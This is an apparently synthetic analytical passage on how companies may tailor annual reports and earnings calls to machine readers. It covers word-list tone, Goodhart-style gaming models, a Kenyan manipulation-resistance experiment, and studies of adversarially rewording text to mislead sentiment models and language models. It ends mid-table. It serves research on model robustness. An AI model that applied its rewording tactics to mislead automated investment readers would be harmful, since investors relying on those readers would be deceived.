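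The outcome was the share of sentences in management's discussion that FinBERT classed as negative. After BERT's release, this share fell more at companies that scored higher on either measure. By a rough conversion of the estimates, it fell about 0.4 percentage points more at a company with 10 percentage points more AI ownership. That is about two sentences in a discussion of 500.

The result is useful because it comes from a different event and uses different measures of readership, but it is limited evidence on its own.

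The "after" period is only 2019, because the researchers dropped 2018 and their data end in 2019. FinBERT, the program that scored the reports, dates from 2020, so no company could have tested its 2019 report on it. The test also has no counterpart to the general word list, so a real improvement in these companies' business could produce the same fall. When Cao and colleagues added the section of the 10-K that describes the business, the estimate for AI ownership shrank by about a quarter and the one for investors' location by about two-fifths. The estimates would naturally shrink somewhat if that section contains little bad news.

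### Whether the readers changed too

If companies were writing for software that used the finance list, some investors must have been using such software. *Textual Analysis of Annual Reports in Hedge Fund Industry* (Zeng, 2023) gives evidence that they were. The study covers American 10-Ks and funds that report their American shareholdings, so it does not show whether the pattern holds in other countries, such as China.

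Zeng matched hedge funds' internet addresses to the SEC's log and found 654 funds that had downloaded filings by machine in at least one quarter. When the tone of a downloaded report was one standard deviation worse, these funds cut their holding of the stock by about 2 percent on average. Tone had no such effect on their holdings in companies whose reports they had not downloaded, or on the holdings of banks and insurers that downloaded reports in bulk.

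The timing fits the first view well. After Loughran and McDonald published their finance word list, the funds' trades began to follow tone as measured by that list, and the general list's influence declined. After 2018, their trades began to follow BERT's scores. The better predictor of the trades changed when a new tool came out, which would be hard to explain if the funds were instead trading on facts that happen to go with negative words.

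Zeng's finding that the funds did not trade on the frequency of legal words fits poorly with the first view. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the use of legal words fell by about a tenth for each standard-deviation increase in machine downloads, a larger proportional fall than for negative words. Companies may have cut legal words without knowing which of the published word lists investors used. But a change in lawyers' templates, or fewer lawsuits as the crisis faded, would explain the fall at least as well.

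Zeng's work supports one link in the argument, but a full replication would have to repeat the word-list test on companies. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists more than two dozen works that cite the working paper by Cao and colleagues. None mentions a replication attempt in its title, though a paper could repeat the test without saying so there. The download logs are public and Bill McDonald provides the text of 10-Ks online, so other researchers could rerun most of the analysis.

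### An experiment on Chinese companies

The most direct evidence that machine readers change what managers say comes from China, and it does not show managers trying to please the machines. *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment at 2,734 online earnings conferences between April and June 2025. At these conferences, investors type questions and managers of listed companies answer in public.

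The researchers sent each company four standard questions, on its current results, its growth prospects, and its industry's current performance and future. A computer randomly chose half the companies to get the questions in ordinary human phrasing. The other half got the same questions in robotic language, with a tag such as "[inquiry-001]" and, where the platform allowed it, a chatbot's profile picture. Because the assignment was random, a recovering economy or a new legal template cannot explain a difference between the groups.

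In *Talk to AI-Equipped Investors*, Ni (2025) reports that managers were 13 percent less likely to answer the AI-styled questions and gave less positive answers when they did. Both effects were strongest for questions about the industry's current performance. Ni attributes part of the decline in disclosure to managers behaving less strategically, which would fit the second view that machine readers make disclosure harder to fake.

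The result may have more ordinary explanations. A manager may take a tagged, robotic question for spam, or may see no point in being warm to a program that will not buy shares because of it. The experiment also changed who seemed to be asking, but machines could read the answers in both groups, and a manager replying to a human knows, or could know, that software will process the reply. The researchers registered the trial in September 2025, three months after the last conference, so the registration cannot show that they chose their outcomes in advance.

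### The years of language models

In Bar-Hava's study of 108 management discussions from 2021 to 2024, tone grew more positive. The study is the best-known evidence from American companies since ChatGPT's release. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' legal liability, reports that she compared her findings with a 2008 study in which better-performing companies wrote shorter and simpler reports.

The sample is too small to show that companies were writing for algorithms. The 108 reports come from only 27 companies, and a company's reports tend to resemble one another from year to year, so they provide far less evidence than 108 independent reports would. The worst-performing 25% would be about seven companies, and unusually positive reports from two or three of them could produce the study's finding that the most positive reports often came from the worst performers.

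The period also begins during the pandemic, and words such as "might" and "could" would probably have become rarer as the pandemic receded, whether or not machines were reading. A rise in positive tone that sped up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be stronger evidence that machine readers caused the change than the steady rise she describes.

Investors who use software tend to share her interpretation. *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, links executives' unusually optimistic talk to their awareness that software analyses what they say. In Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*, Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago says that companies can write disclosures in ways that draw favourable responses from language models. Neither article shows how many companies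 do this. Companies now also draft some of their text with AI, which could change its tone even if nobody was thinking about machine readers.

Comparisons like those Cao and colleagues made are getting harder because so few companies lack machine readers. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* describes a survey of institutional investors in which only 12 percent knew about AI but were not actively using it.

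### A test for current readers

Researchers could instead vary what companies know about their readers, as the Chinese experiment did, and then examine the companies' next annual reports. A few months before drafting begins, a data vendor could send each company one of three randomly assigned sets of accurate readership data. Some companies would learn how many people had opened their last filing. Others would learn how often AI tools had queried it. The rest would get the AI count, the score that one named language model had given the filing, and the passages that had lowered the score.

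If companies that saw the AI count changed their wording more than those that saw the human count, awareness of machine readers would be the cause. More positive wording without better results would support the first view, and more specific wording would support the second. If the two groups wrote alike, the third view would have more support.

To find out whether companies write for a particular score, the researchers would need a second model that no company had heard about from them. With $A$ as the score from the named model and $B$ as the score from the other, both on the same scale, the test for company $i$ is:

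$$A_i - B_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Told}_i + \gamma\,(A_{i,0} - B_{i,0}) + \varepsilon_i$$

$\text{Told}$ equals 1 for companies that saw their score and 0 for those that saw only the AI count. The scores marked 0 come from the previous year's filing. Better news or clearer writing should raise both scores by similar amounts, so a positive $\beta$ would mean that companies had raised the score they knew about by more than the other. The second model would serve as a comparison, as the general word list did in 2011, but it would be a better one because both models would respond to real bad news.

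The 2011 change was about 0.15 standard deviations of the finance-list count for each standard deviation of machine downloads. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, the experiment would need about 700 companies in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjust for each company's previous filing. The Chinese experiment had about 1,350 companies in each of its two groups, and its registered outcomes include the tone of the companies' later mandatory reports. Results on that outcome would come closer to showing whether machine readers caused the change in wording than anything Ni has reported from the conferences.

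## How much a signal loses once writers know it is scored

Even if companies cut negative words because software counts them, the count could still be useful. If every company removed 40 negative words from its annual report, their ranking would hardly change, and an analyst who knew about the habit could add the 40 back. How much usefulness the count loses depends on how much companies differ in their editing and how much of that difference readers can see.

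### Goodhart's law and cheap talk

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern seen in past data tends to "collapse" when someone starts using it to control what people do. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a broader form, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so a school might use it to choose pupils. Parents who find out can fill the attic with unread books.

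A signal often weakens without collapsing once people know it is scored. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research on a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16 percent, apparently to look poorer. The question became less reliable, but most owners still answered it truthfully.

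Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody can check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and the reader want similar things. Suppose investors think a central bank is equally likely to choose any interest rate from 0 to 10 percent, and the bank wants them to expect 1 percentage point more than it plans. Investors wouldn't believe an exact rate, because the bank would be tempted to add a point, but they could believe "low" for rates below 3 percent and "high" for the rest. They would then expect 1.5 percent after "low" and 6.5 percent after "high". A bank that plans 2 percent wants them to expect 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so it truthfully says "low". If the bank wanted investors to expect at least 2.5 points more than it planned, they would have no reason to believe anything it said.

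A company usually wants a higher share price whatever it is really worth, so if misleading wording carried no penalty, investors would ignore its filings, an outcome economists call babbling. The threat of lawsuits and lost reputation prevents this. In the model below, such penalties protect the signal, but differences in penalties between companies damage it when readers can't see them. Cao and colleagues are therefore only partly right to suggest that filings stay informative because the penalties, and the benefits of a good tone, differ between companies.

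### A model of an inflated score

The model is a simple case of one in Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. A company of quality $q$ publishes a score, such as how positive its annual report sounds. The score is $s = q + m$, where $m$ is how much the company inflates it. Quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Readers estimate quality by multiplying the score by a weight, $b$, and subtracting a constant for average inflation. Each extra unit of score therefore raises their estimate by $b$, and that is the company's gain. Inflating by $m$ costs the company $m^2/2k$, where $k$ is how easily it can inflate. Its net gain is

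$$bm - \frac{m^2}{2k},$$

which is largest when $m = bk$. A company inflates more when readers rely more on the score and when inflating is easier.

Suppose that $k$ is 2 for every company and that readers know this. If readers give the score its full weight ($b = 1$), every company inflates its score by 2. Readers subtract 2 and learn each company's quality exactly. Inflating gains the companies nothing, but a company that stopped would seem worse than it is, because readers would still subtract 2.

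Now suppose that $k$ varies between companies, with variance $v$, and has nothing to do with quality. At full weight, a score of 3 could come from a company with quality 1 and $k = 2$, or from a better one with quality 2 and $k = 1$. Readers can subtract average inflation but not each company's own. The remaining inflation has variance $b^2v$, so the score has variance $1 + b^2v$. The best weight is the covariance of quality and score, which is 1, divided by the variance of the score:

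$$b = \frac{1}{1 + b^2v}$$

The weight appears on both sides of the equation because it affects how much companies inflate. With $v = 1$, the weight is about 0.68. Readers recover 68 percent of the variation in quality, and their estimates have an error variance of 0.32.

A reader could find this weight by trial and error. Full weight is best when scores are honest, but once companies respond to it, the best weight drops to 0.5. Companies then inflate less, which raises the best weight to 0.8. The next update lowers it to 0.61, and it eventually settles near 0.68. If $v$ is above 4, the weight doesn't settle. With $v = 10$, a reader who keeps updating ends up switching between about 0.11 and 0.89. Funds that regularly retrain their software on new filings could have the same problem.

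Only differences that readers can't see count towards $v$. If the risk of being sued depended mainly on a company's industry, for example, a reader could subtract a different amount for each industry. Readers would find it much harder to adjust for a finance chief's private worries about a bonus.

How much readers learn also depends on which companies inflate most. If weaker companies inflate more, with a correlation of −0.5 between $q$ and $k$, readers recover only 47 percent of the variation in quality. If stronger companies inflate more, with a correlation of 0.5, readers recover 85 percent, because inflation is then a sign of quality. Bar-Hava found that the worst performers often wrote the most positive reports, which would suggest the first case if it held more widely.

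### Why a reader might underuse the score

Frankel and Kartik's main result is that a reader who can commit to a weight in advance should choose one below 0.68. For any weight $b$, the error variance is

$$(1-b)^2 + vb^4.$$

The first term is real quality that the reader fails to credit, and the second is inflation that the reader mistakes for quality. With $v = 1$, a weight of about 0.59 minimizes the total, at 0.29 instead of 0.32.

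With a weight of 0.68, the reader makes the best use of the scores as they are, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. A lower weight also gives every company less reason to inflate, which makes the scores more accurate. At 0.59, this gain in accuracy outweighs the loss from using the scores slightly less well.

The table gives the results for other values of $v$.

| Variance of $k$ | Weight without commitment | Error variance | Weight with commitment | Error variance |
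|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Commitment helps only modestly in these cases, and it is hard to keep. Once companies have written their reports for a reader who gives them a weight of 0.59, the best weight is 0.74. If the reader switches to 0.74, companies will not believe the reader's commitment next year and will go back to inflating their reports more.

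A fund that deliberately underused the information in filings would lose money to competitors that didn't. Frankel and Kartik therefore predict the higher weight in a competitive market. They see the lower weight as advice for a reader with market power, such as a dominant search engine, or as a possible aim for government intervention. A supervisor that scores filings for its own use can commit to the lower weight more easily than a fund can.

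In the model, wording changes that raise a score have no value to readers. That fits a company that changes "declined" to "developed differently than expected", but not one that raises its score by explaining its results more clearly.

### Scoring rules that expect manipulation

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can alter an application at a cost. The Jury tries to judge the Contestant as they were before any alterations. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so alterations are worth making only if they cost less than 2.

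Suppose a fund wants to avoid companies whose reports, before any polishing, would have more than 2 negative words per 100. Every company is willing to cut up to 0.3 to pass. The fund should then set its limit at 1.7. A company that starts at 1.9 can get under the limit, and one that starts at 2.1 can't, so the fund sorts both correctly. But the first company now has to polish its report, even though the fund would have accepted the original. And if some companies could cut 0.6 and others only 0.1, no single limit would sort them all correctly. A varying $k$ causes the same difficulty in the model.

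Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get very close to the best possible rule when costs have a simple form, as with books, where going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method reliably solves large cases in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally best rule is hard, under a similar assumption about what computers can solve quickly.

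These results concern the hardest cases, and a rough allowance for manipulation may still be better than none. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of the effort spammers needed to change their reviews were well off. But they modelled the spammers' responses rather than observing them.

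Charles Goodhart himself later returned to the subject in Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, which studies penalised regression, a common technique that shrinks a program's weights to stop it from treating chance patterns as real. They showed that it makes biased predictions if the program learns from honest data and then scores people who manipulate theirs. For some kinds of manipulation cost, they offer a remedy. The programmer works out how people would respond to a set of weights, changes the training data to match, and then measures the error. According to Frankel and Kartik, most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis covers manipulation that destroys no information once readers allow for it, as when every company has the same $k$.

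Shrinking all the weights in a scoring rule is a poor substitute for working out which inputs people can change. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule with two inputs, one of which predicted better but was much easier to manipulate. When they increased the penalty in LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weights, LASSO dropped the harder-to-manipulate input first.

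### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then recruited 1,557 smartphone owners around Nairobi to test a manipulation-resistant rule. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they made calls and sent texts. The app imitated lenders that use this kind of data to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead.

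The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit. In randomly chosen weeks, a participant might earn 3 shillings for every text sent, or a payment for every incoming call. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of ability to game the app found it 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. Those who said they had strong technical skills found it only about 10 percent easier than the rest, so asking about skills would have missed most of the difference.

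The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, having a high income. The standard rule for income added 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The resistant rule paid almost the same for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, because anyone can send fewer texts. It also ignored incoming texts and made a small deduction for texts sent in the evening. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the exact formula and a calculator showing what each change would earn, while the others had to guess.

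When participants saw the formula, the typical error across rules for income, intelligence and phone activity averaged \$4.93 with the standard rule and \$4.31 with the resistant one, a 13 percent reduction. When the formula was secret, the error was \$4.00 with the standard rule and \$3.80 with the resistant one. In the 2025 version of the study, disclosing the formula made the standard rule 23 percent less accurate and the resistant rule 9.3 percent less accurate. The resistant rule therefore prevented 59 percent of the loss of accuracy from disclosure, with a margin of error from roughly 22 to 96 percent.

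The experiment is good evidence that a scorer can publish a rule and still limit gaming, but some of the rules predicted little to begin with. Before anyone had a reason to cheat, twelve measures of phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income or intelligence, compared with 76 percent for phone activity. Participants also had a week to respond to each challenge, whereas a company has months to prepare an annual report and can pay for advice.

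A fund can't run the first stage on companies by paying them at random to avoid certain words, but it might be able to use expert judgement instead. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to the payments. The predictions underestimated how hard it was for participants to change their behaviour, but the predicted and measured difficulty had a correlation of 0.75. People who draft filings could similarly rate how easily a company can avoid each negative word. A word count designed to resist manipulation would then give "declined" less weight than "restatement", which is harder to avoid.

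### Whether tone lost its value after 2011

In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), Loughran and McDonald used filings from 1994 to 2008 to link their word lists to share returns around the filing date, as well as to trading volume, fraud and weak financial controls.

Cao and colleagues report in a footnote that tone measured with the finance list became worse at predicting share returns after 2011, though they do not say by how much. They consider this consistent with tone becoming a less reliable signal. But they point out that predictors commonly weaken after researchers publish them, as David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff found in 2016. If traders learn that gloomy reports come before low returns, they sell as soon as a gloomy report appears. The price then falls at once, which leaves less of a later fall to predict, even if the report is as truthful as ever.

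The size of the wording change makes polishing look like the smaller part of the explanation. The standard deviation of the finance-list count is equal to about 240 negative words in a 40,000-word filing, and companies cut at most 44 for each standard deviation of machine downloads. Suppose those cuts were unrelated to how companies were really doing, and readers made no allowance for them. They would add about $44^2$ to a variance of $240^2$, so the count would keep about 97 percent of its power to explain differences between companies:

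$$\frac{240^2}{240^2 + 44^2} \approx 0.97$$

This rough calculation covers only editing that increases with machine downloads. Companies may also have edited for reasons that downloads don't capture, and that editing could have weakened the signal more. But if tone's predictive power fell by, say, half, the cuts that Cao and colleagues measured could not account for much of the drop.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing more than later returns.

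| Test | If traders act on tone sooner | If companies polish tone |
|---|---|---|
| Share returns in later months | Tone predicts them less well | Tone predicts them less well |
| Price reaction on the filing day | Stronger | Weaker |
| Next year's earnings, fraud and lawsuits | Tone predicts them as well as before | Tone predicts them less well |
| Easily replaced words compared with unavoidable ones | Both predict returns less well | Easily replaced words lose more |

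The third test is the most useful because traders can remove a pattern from share prices but can't change how well a report predicts next year's profits. But earnings were unusually hard to predict in the financial crisis, so researchers would need a comparison. Executives' unscripted answers on earnings calls would be a reasonable choice because companies can't edit them as thoroughly as a written report.

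Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, made a similar comparison, but of words' meanings rather than their predictive power. They trained a program separately on each year's text to represent every word by the words that appear near it. A negative word scored highly if it usually appeared in contexts similar to those of other negative words and different from those of positive ones. The texts included 199,176 annual reports from 1997 to 2018, answers from 194,928 earnings calls and 6.4 million news articles.

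Negative words on the finance list gradually became less negative in annual reports, relative to the same words in call answers and the news. Positive words showed no such difference. The share of sentences that mixed positive and negative words roughly doubled. Zheng and colleagues suggest that managers were softening bad news by putting good news next to it, which would make a negative word less informative even if a company used it as often as before.

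The negative words were also milder after 2011 than before, which seems to support the polishing explanation. But the test behind this finding replaced the yearly trend with a split at 2011, and a steady softening since 1997 would produce the same result. A split at 2002, when new rules on financial controls arrived, gave a similar result. The annual reports also changed. Since late 2005, most companies have had to include a section on risk factors, which is full of negative words about things that may never happen. That could explain some of the softening, and some of the 85 percent rise in the share of negative words between 1997 and 2018.

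The words that kept their negative meaning still contained useful information. When the share of strongly negative words in management's discussion was one standard deviation higher, the odds of accounting fraud were 20.3 percent higher and future earnings were about 5 percent of a standard deviation lower. Words with weaker scores had no statistically significant link to either. Zheng and colleagues do not report whether these links weakened after 2011. It would come close to a test of the argument to split the same data at that year and separate words that companies can easily replace from those they can't.

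## Whether language models are harder to mislead than word counters

A company can improve its score on a word list by replacing "sales declined" with "sales were lower". A language model should treat the two alike, because they mean the same thing. It should also recognise good news phrased in negative words, such as "growth slowed less than expected", which a word counter may mark down for "slowed" (Fortune, 2025). As investors move from word counters to language models, swapping words should therefore stop working.

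But language models have their own weaknesses. Some give weight to an upbeat tone even when no facts support it, and some can find a disclosure in a long filing but fail to factor it into their assessment. A company that learned of these weaknesses could word its disclosures to exploit them.

### Rewording a sentence

In *Sentiment Spin* (Leippold, 2023), GPT-3 reworded sentences from a public collection that people had labelled by tone. The new wording misled word-list methods on nearly 99 percent of the negative sentences, but methods that use context, such as BERT, were robust to it.

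Language models became less accurate when sentences were reworded to mislead them. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to paraphrase sentences until two finance models, FinBERT and FinGPT, changed their sentiment labels. (This FinBERT was trained on financial news and is different from the one Cao and colleagues ran on 10-Ks.) According to a newsletter summary by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, accuracy fell from 97.2 to 71.0 percent for FinBERT and from 99.2 to 78.5 percent for FinGPT. For example, a model might label "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" positive, but label the sentence neutral when it begins "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million". The method requires access to the model being attacked, and anyone can download FinBERT.

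Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, replaced one key term in each sentence with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", and left the names and numbers unchanged. FinBERT kept its original sentiment label for 288 of 317 sentences. Some of the swaps, such as "revenue" to "cost", may not fully reverse the news, because a growing company's costs normally rise. Even so, the result suggests that FinBERT relies heavily on surrounding words such as "rose", and that a writer could mislead it by surrounding a bad figure with words typical of good news.

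FinBERT predates ChatGPT and labels short passages, so its failures are weak evidence about the general-purpose models that investors now use to read whole documents.

### Which scores predict better

In *Familiar Signal, New Context*, written for S&P Global Market Intelligence, Ao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with a word list for scoring American earnings calls. They simulated a strategy that buys shares in the companies with the best scores and bets against those with the worst. Since 2010 it would have earned 8.4 percent a year using the language model's scores and 4.2 percent using the word list's. The two sets of scores were correlated, so the model seems to measure much the same thing as the word list, but better.

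The word-list strategy has weakened in recent years, while the strategy based on the language model's scores for financial results has kept earning strong returns. Ao and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of investors using word lists and to companies refining their language to game the lists. Returns alone cannot show how much each cause contributed. AllianceBernstein, a fund manager, found that signals from context-aware programs had also weakened, and in a 2024 commentary on Advisor Perspectives it said this was because company managers were using more positive phrasing. If that is right, rewording can also affect programs that do more than count words.

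S&P Global sells the data behind its study, so it has an interest in the result. The simulation may also overstate the language model's performance. For example, a model trained on text written up to 2023 may have picked up hints about how companies fared after their 2012 calls. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, call this a "time-traveler's advantage", and a word list can gain much less from it.

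Language models also do better on written earnings releases. *The News in Earnings Announcement Disclosures* (Siano, 2025) found that a language model's reading explained three times as much of the immediate movement in share prices as word lists and older machine-learning methods did. Most of the news came from text that described numbers, appeared near the beginning or gave new information. The S&P Global study similarly found that trading on scores for statements about financial results earned 6.4 percent a year, compared with 2.8 percent for statements about the wider economy.

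This is reassuring, because companies have less freedom when they describe a number than when they describe their customers' mood. But a model could outperform a word list by interpreting statements about profit more accurately and still respond to empty optimism. To test for this, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the facts the same.

### Changing the words and keeping the facts

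Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, tested how rewording executives' prepared remarks changes a program's predictions. He first trained the program on a sample of 35,203 calls by 5,370 companies. It learned to use the remarks and 446 measures of each company's accounts and shares to predict both analysts' forecasts and the earnings that followed. He then had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rewrite the remarks to sound more optimistic, more uncertain or different in one of four other ways, and instructed it to preserve the figures. A second copy of the model checked the rewrites, and Matera discarded the ones that failed. He ran the rest through the program and recorded how its predictions changed.

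On a $50 share, the more optimistic wording raised the program's prediction of analysts' annual earnings forecasts by about 17 cents and its prediction of actual earnings by about 13 cents. More uncertain wording lowered the predicted forecasts by about 5 cents and the predicted earnings by about 21 cents. Matera concludes that analysts overreact to optimism and underreact to uncertainty.

No analyst read the rewritten calls, so these results are a program's guesses about how analysts would respond. They are better evidence about machine readers. Rewriting an old call cannot change what the company went on to earn, so when the program adds 13 cents to its earnings prediction, the wording has misled it. But the program was easy to mislead because Matera had hidden every number in the text, so it could not check the tone against the results quoted there. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain,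 because the paper gives exactly the same effect on the program's prediction of actual earnings, 0.2576% of the share price, for optimistic and confident wording, which may be a copying error.

*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) tested six small language models on short fictional earnings announcements that included the numbers. The models had to predict whether the shares would do better or worse than the market the next day. Actual earnings stayed fixed, but they beat analysts' expectations in half the cases and missed them in the other half. Each announcement came with upbeat or gloomy commentary, which the text described as opinion containing no additional facts. The announcements also came with information on whether the shares had recently risen or fallen.

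The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the model's probability of a positive answer. The last column shows how often the model correctly told a beat from a miss when asked directly; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Upbeat instead of gloomy commentary | Earnings beat instead of miss | Recognised a beat or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
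| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 55% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 30.4 | −0.2 | 64% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 9.8 | 86.8 | 96% |

The smallest models could barely tell whether earnings had beaten or missed expectations, so they had little to base their forecasts on except tone and recent share prices. Phi-3.5-mini is more worrying because it usually recognised the earnings result, yet the commentary moved its forecast almost seven times as much as the result did. Only the largest model mainly followed earnings, and the commentary still shifted its forecast by about 10 points.

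Commercial chatbots run on far larger models, and the jump in the last row suggests that they would do better. But the experiment tested only six models from four families, so it cannot show that size is the reason. Tone contained no information in this experiment, but real executives' tone can, so following it is not always a mistake.

### Habits a writer could learn

Li and colleagues gave a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, 7,114 earnings releases from 1,000 companies and prompted it to pick the three most useful sentences in each, then forecast the next year's earnings. It tended to pick sentences that came early, were easy to read, discussed the future or sounded negative. A company could exploit the first three tendencies by opening with good news in clear sentences about the future.

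The preference for negative sentences makes bad news harder to hide from the model, but forecasts were less accurate when the model had picked them, perhaps because it gave them too much weight. If so, even an honest company would have a reason to soften its language. Users would struggle to spot such errors from the model's confidence scores, which did not systematically fall for periods after its training data ended, even though its forecasts became worse.

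Models can also defer to a conclusion that someone else has put in the text. *Fin-Bias* (2026) replaced the rating at the top of analysts' reports with a false one, and the models tended to follow the false rating. A company cannot rate its own shares, but it can open a release with a phrase like "a record quarter". The finding may not apply to such phrases, but this would be easy to test.

Models also favor some company characteristics over others. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that the financial factors they favor differ from model to model, and that a model tends to stick to its preferences when the evidence conflicts. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the reasons models give for choosing one company over another, including expansion plans and a positive tone. According to research cited in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*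 (2026), even a company's name may matter, because a model's prior knowledge of the company can interfere with its reading of the text.

These habits are harder to exploit than a published word list because they differ between models and may change with a new version. But a company can test different wordings of a draft on several popular models and keep the one that scores best. It can do this in minutes, without knowing why that wording works.

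Language models may also catch evasion that a word counter would miss. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *CEOs beware*, describes a study in which GPT-4 Turbo flagged earnings calls as unusual, often because executives gave long answers or dwelt on non-financial topics. Share prices tended to react badly to such calls. But Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, got poor results when they used a language model to score the evasiveness of executives' answers from the text. They tested whether the scores could predict trouble with the SEC, mainly late filings, in a sample of 1,039 calls. Given one call that was followed by trouble and one that was not, the model rated the first as more evasive only 55 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Ranking the calls by length alone was right 71 percent of the time, and a system that also used the sound of the conversation was right 89 percent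 of the time. This is a harsh test, because companies can file late for reasons unrelated to evasion, but the results give little support to the idea that a model can detect evasion from a transcript alone.

### Finding a disclosure and using it

A company has less need to soften bad news if the model gives it no weight anyway. Liu and Liu, whose main model could find an inserted risk disclosure for all twelve companies, also measured whether the disclosure changed its investment judgment. Each disclosure was one paragraph with specific amounts, for example on a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. For comparison, they made five versions of the same text with a neutral paragraph of equal length in its place. At any given length of text, the effect of the disclosure is:

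$$\text{effect} = p - \frac{n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 + n_5}{5}$$

For the main model, $p$ is the probability of a sell judgment with the disclosure, and $n_1$ to $n_5$ are the corresponding probabilities with the five neutral versions. If $p$ were 40 percent and the neutral versions averaged 37 percent, the effect would be 3 percentage points.

The researchers then lengthened the text with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company, so a sensible reader would react to the disclosure the same way at every length.

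For the main model, Qwen3.5 9B, the disclosure raised the probability of a sell judgment by 3.2 points in a text of 2,000 tokens, 0.5 points at 8,000, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. Any inserted paragraph can shift a model's judgment slightly, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant ones per company to measure this noise. The disclosure's effect became indistinguishable from that noise somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on whether the extra text came before or after the company's own. A 40,000-word annual report is roughly 53,000 tokens, well past that range. When asked directly, the model still retrieved the disclosure for every company.

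In long texts, the model still often ranked risks correctly by severity, but severity hardly changed its sell probability. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from almost harmless to close to default. In the short text, the worst version produced a sell probability 23 points higher than the mildest. At 128,000 tokens the gap was only 4 points, but the model still put pairs of versions in the right order 79 percent of the time, down from 93 percent.

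The failure comes later with stronger models. With a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, the effect fell from 10.5 points to 3.4 but stayed statistically significant throughout. A commercial model, qwen3.8-max, estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The disclosure raised this estimate by 6.1 points in the short text and about 3 points in the longest, where Liu and Liu could no longer distinguish the effect from noise. The evidence of a decline is weaker for this model, because chance could explain the drop, and the model kept 88 percent of its response to severity. Liu and Liu did not test the most capable models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may perform even better.

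They also removed real disclosures from twenty complete 10-Ks and tested the 27-billion-parameter model with and without them. In short excerpts, the disclosures raised the probability of a sell judgment by 3.7 percentage points on average, though the margin of error just included zero. In the complete filings they had no effect, even though the model found all twenty when asked. This test is more realistic, but its result is harder to interpret because a complete filing contains other facts about the company that might justify a smaller reaction.

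Liu and Liu examined the main model's internal workings to find where the disclosure gets lost. The model carries information forward through attention, which can draw on any earlier word, and through a running summary of fixed size, which has to hold more as the text grows. They processed a version with the disclosure and a neutral version without it, then swapped the summaries. Using the neutral summary in the disclosure version removed about two-thirds of the disclosure's effect, although the paragraph was still available through attention. Using the disclosure summary in the neutral version created 44 percent of the effect, although the disclosure was nowhere in the text. Blocking attention to the disclosure removed nearly half of its effect, so both routes matter. Liu and Liu think both weaken as other text competes for space.

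They then tried several ways of getting the main model to use the disclosure.

| What the model did before its judgment | Effect of the disclosure at 128,000 tokens (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Read the full text | 0.4 |
| Read the full text, then the disclosure again word for word | 1.3 |
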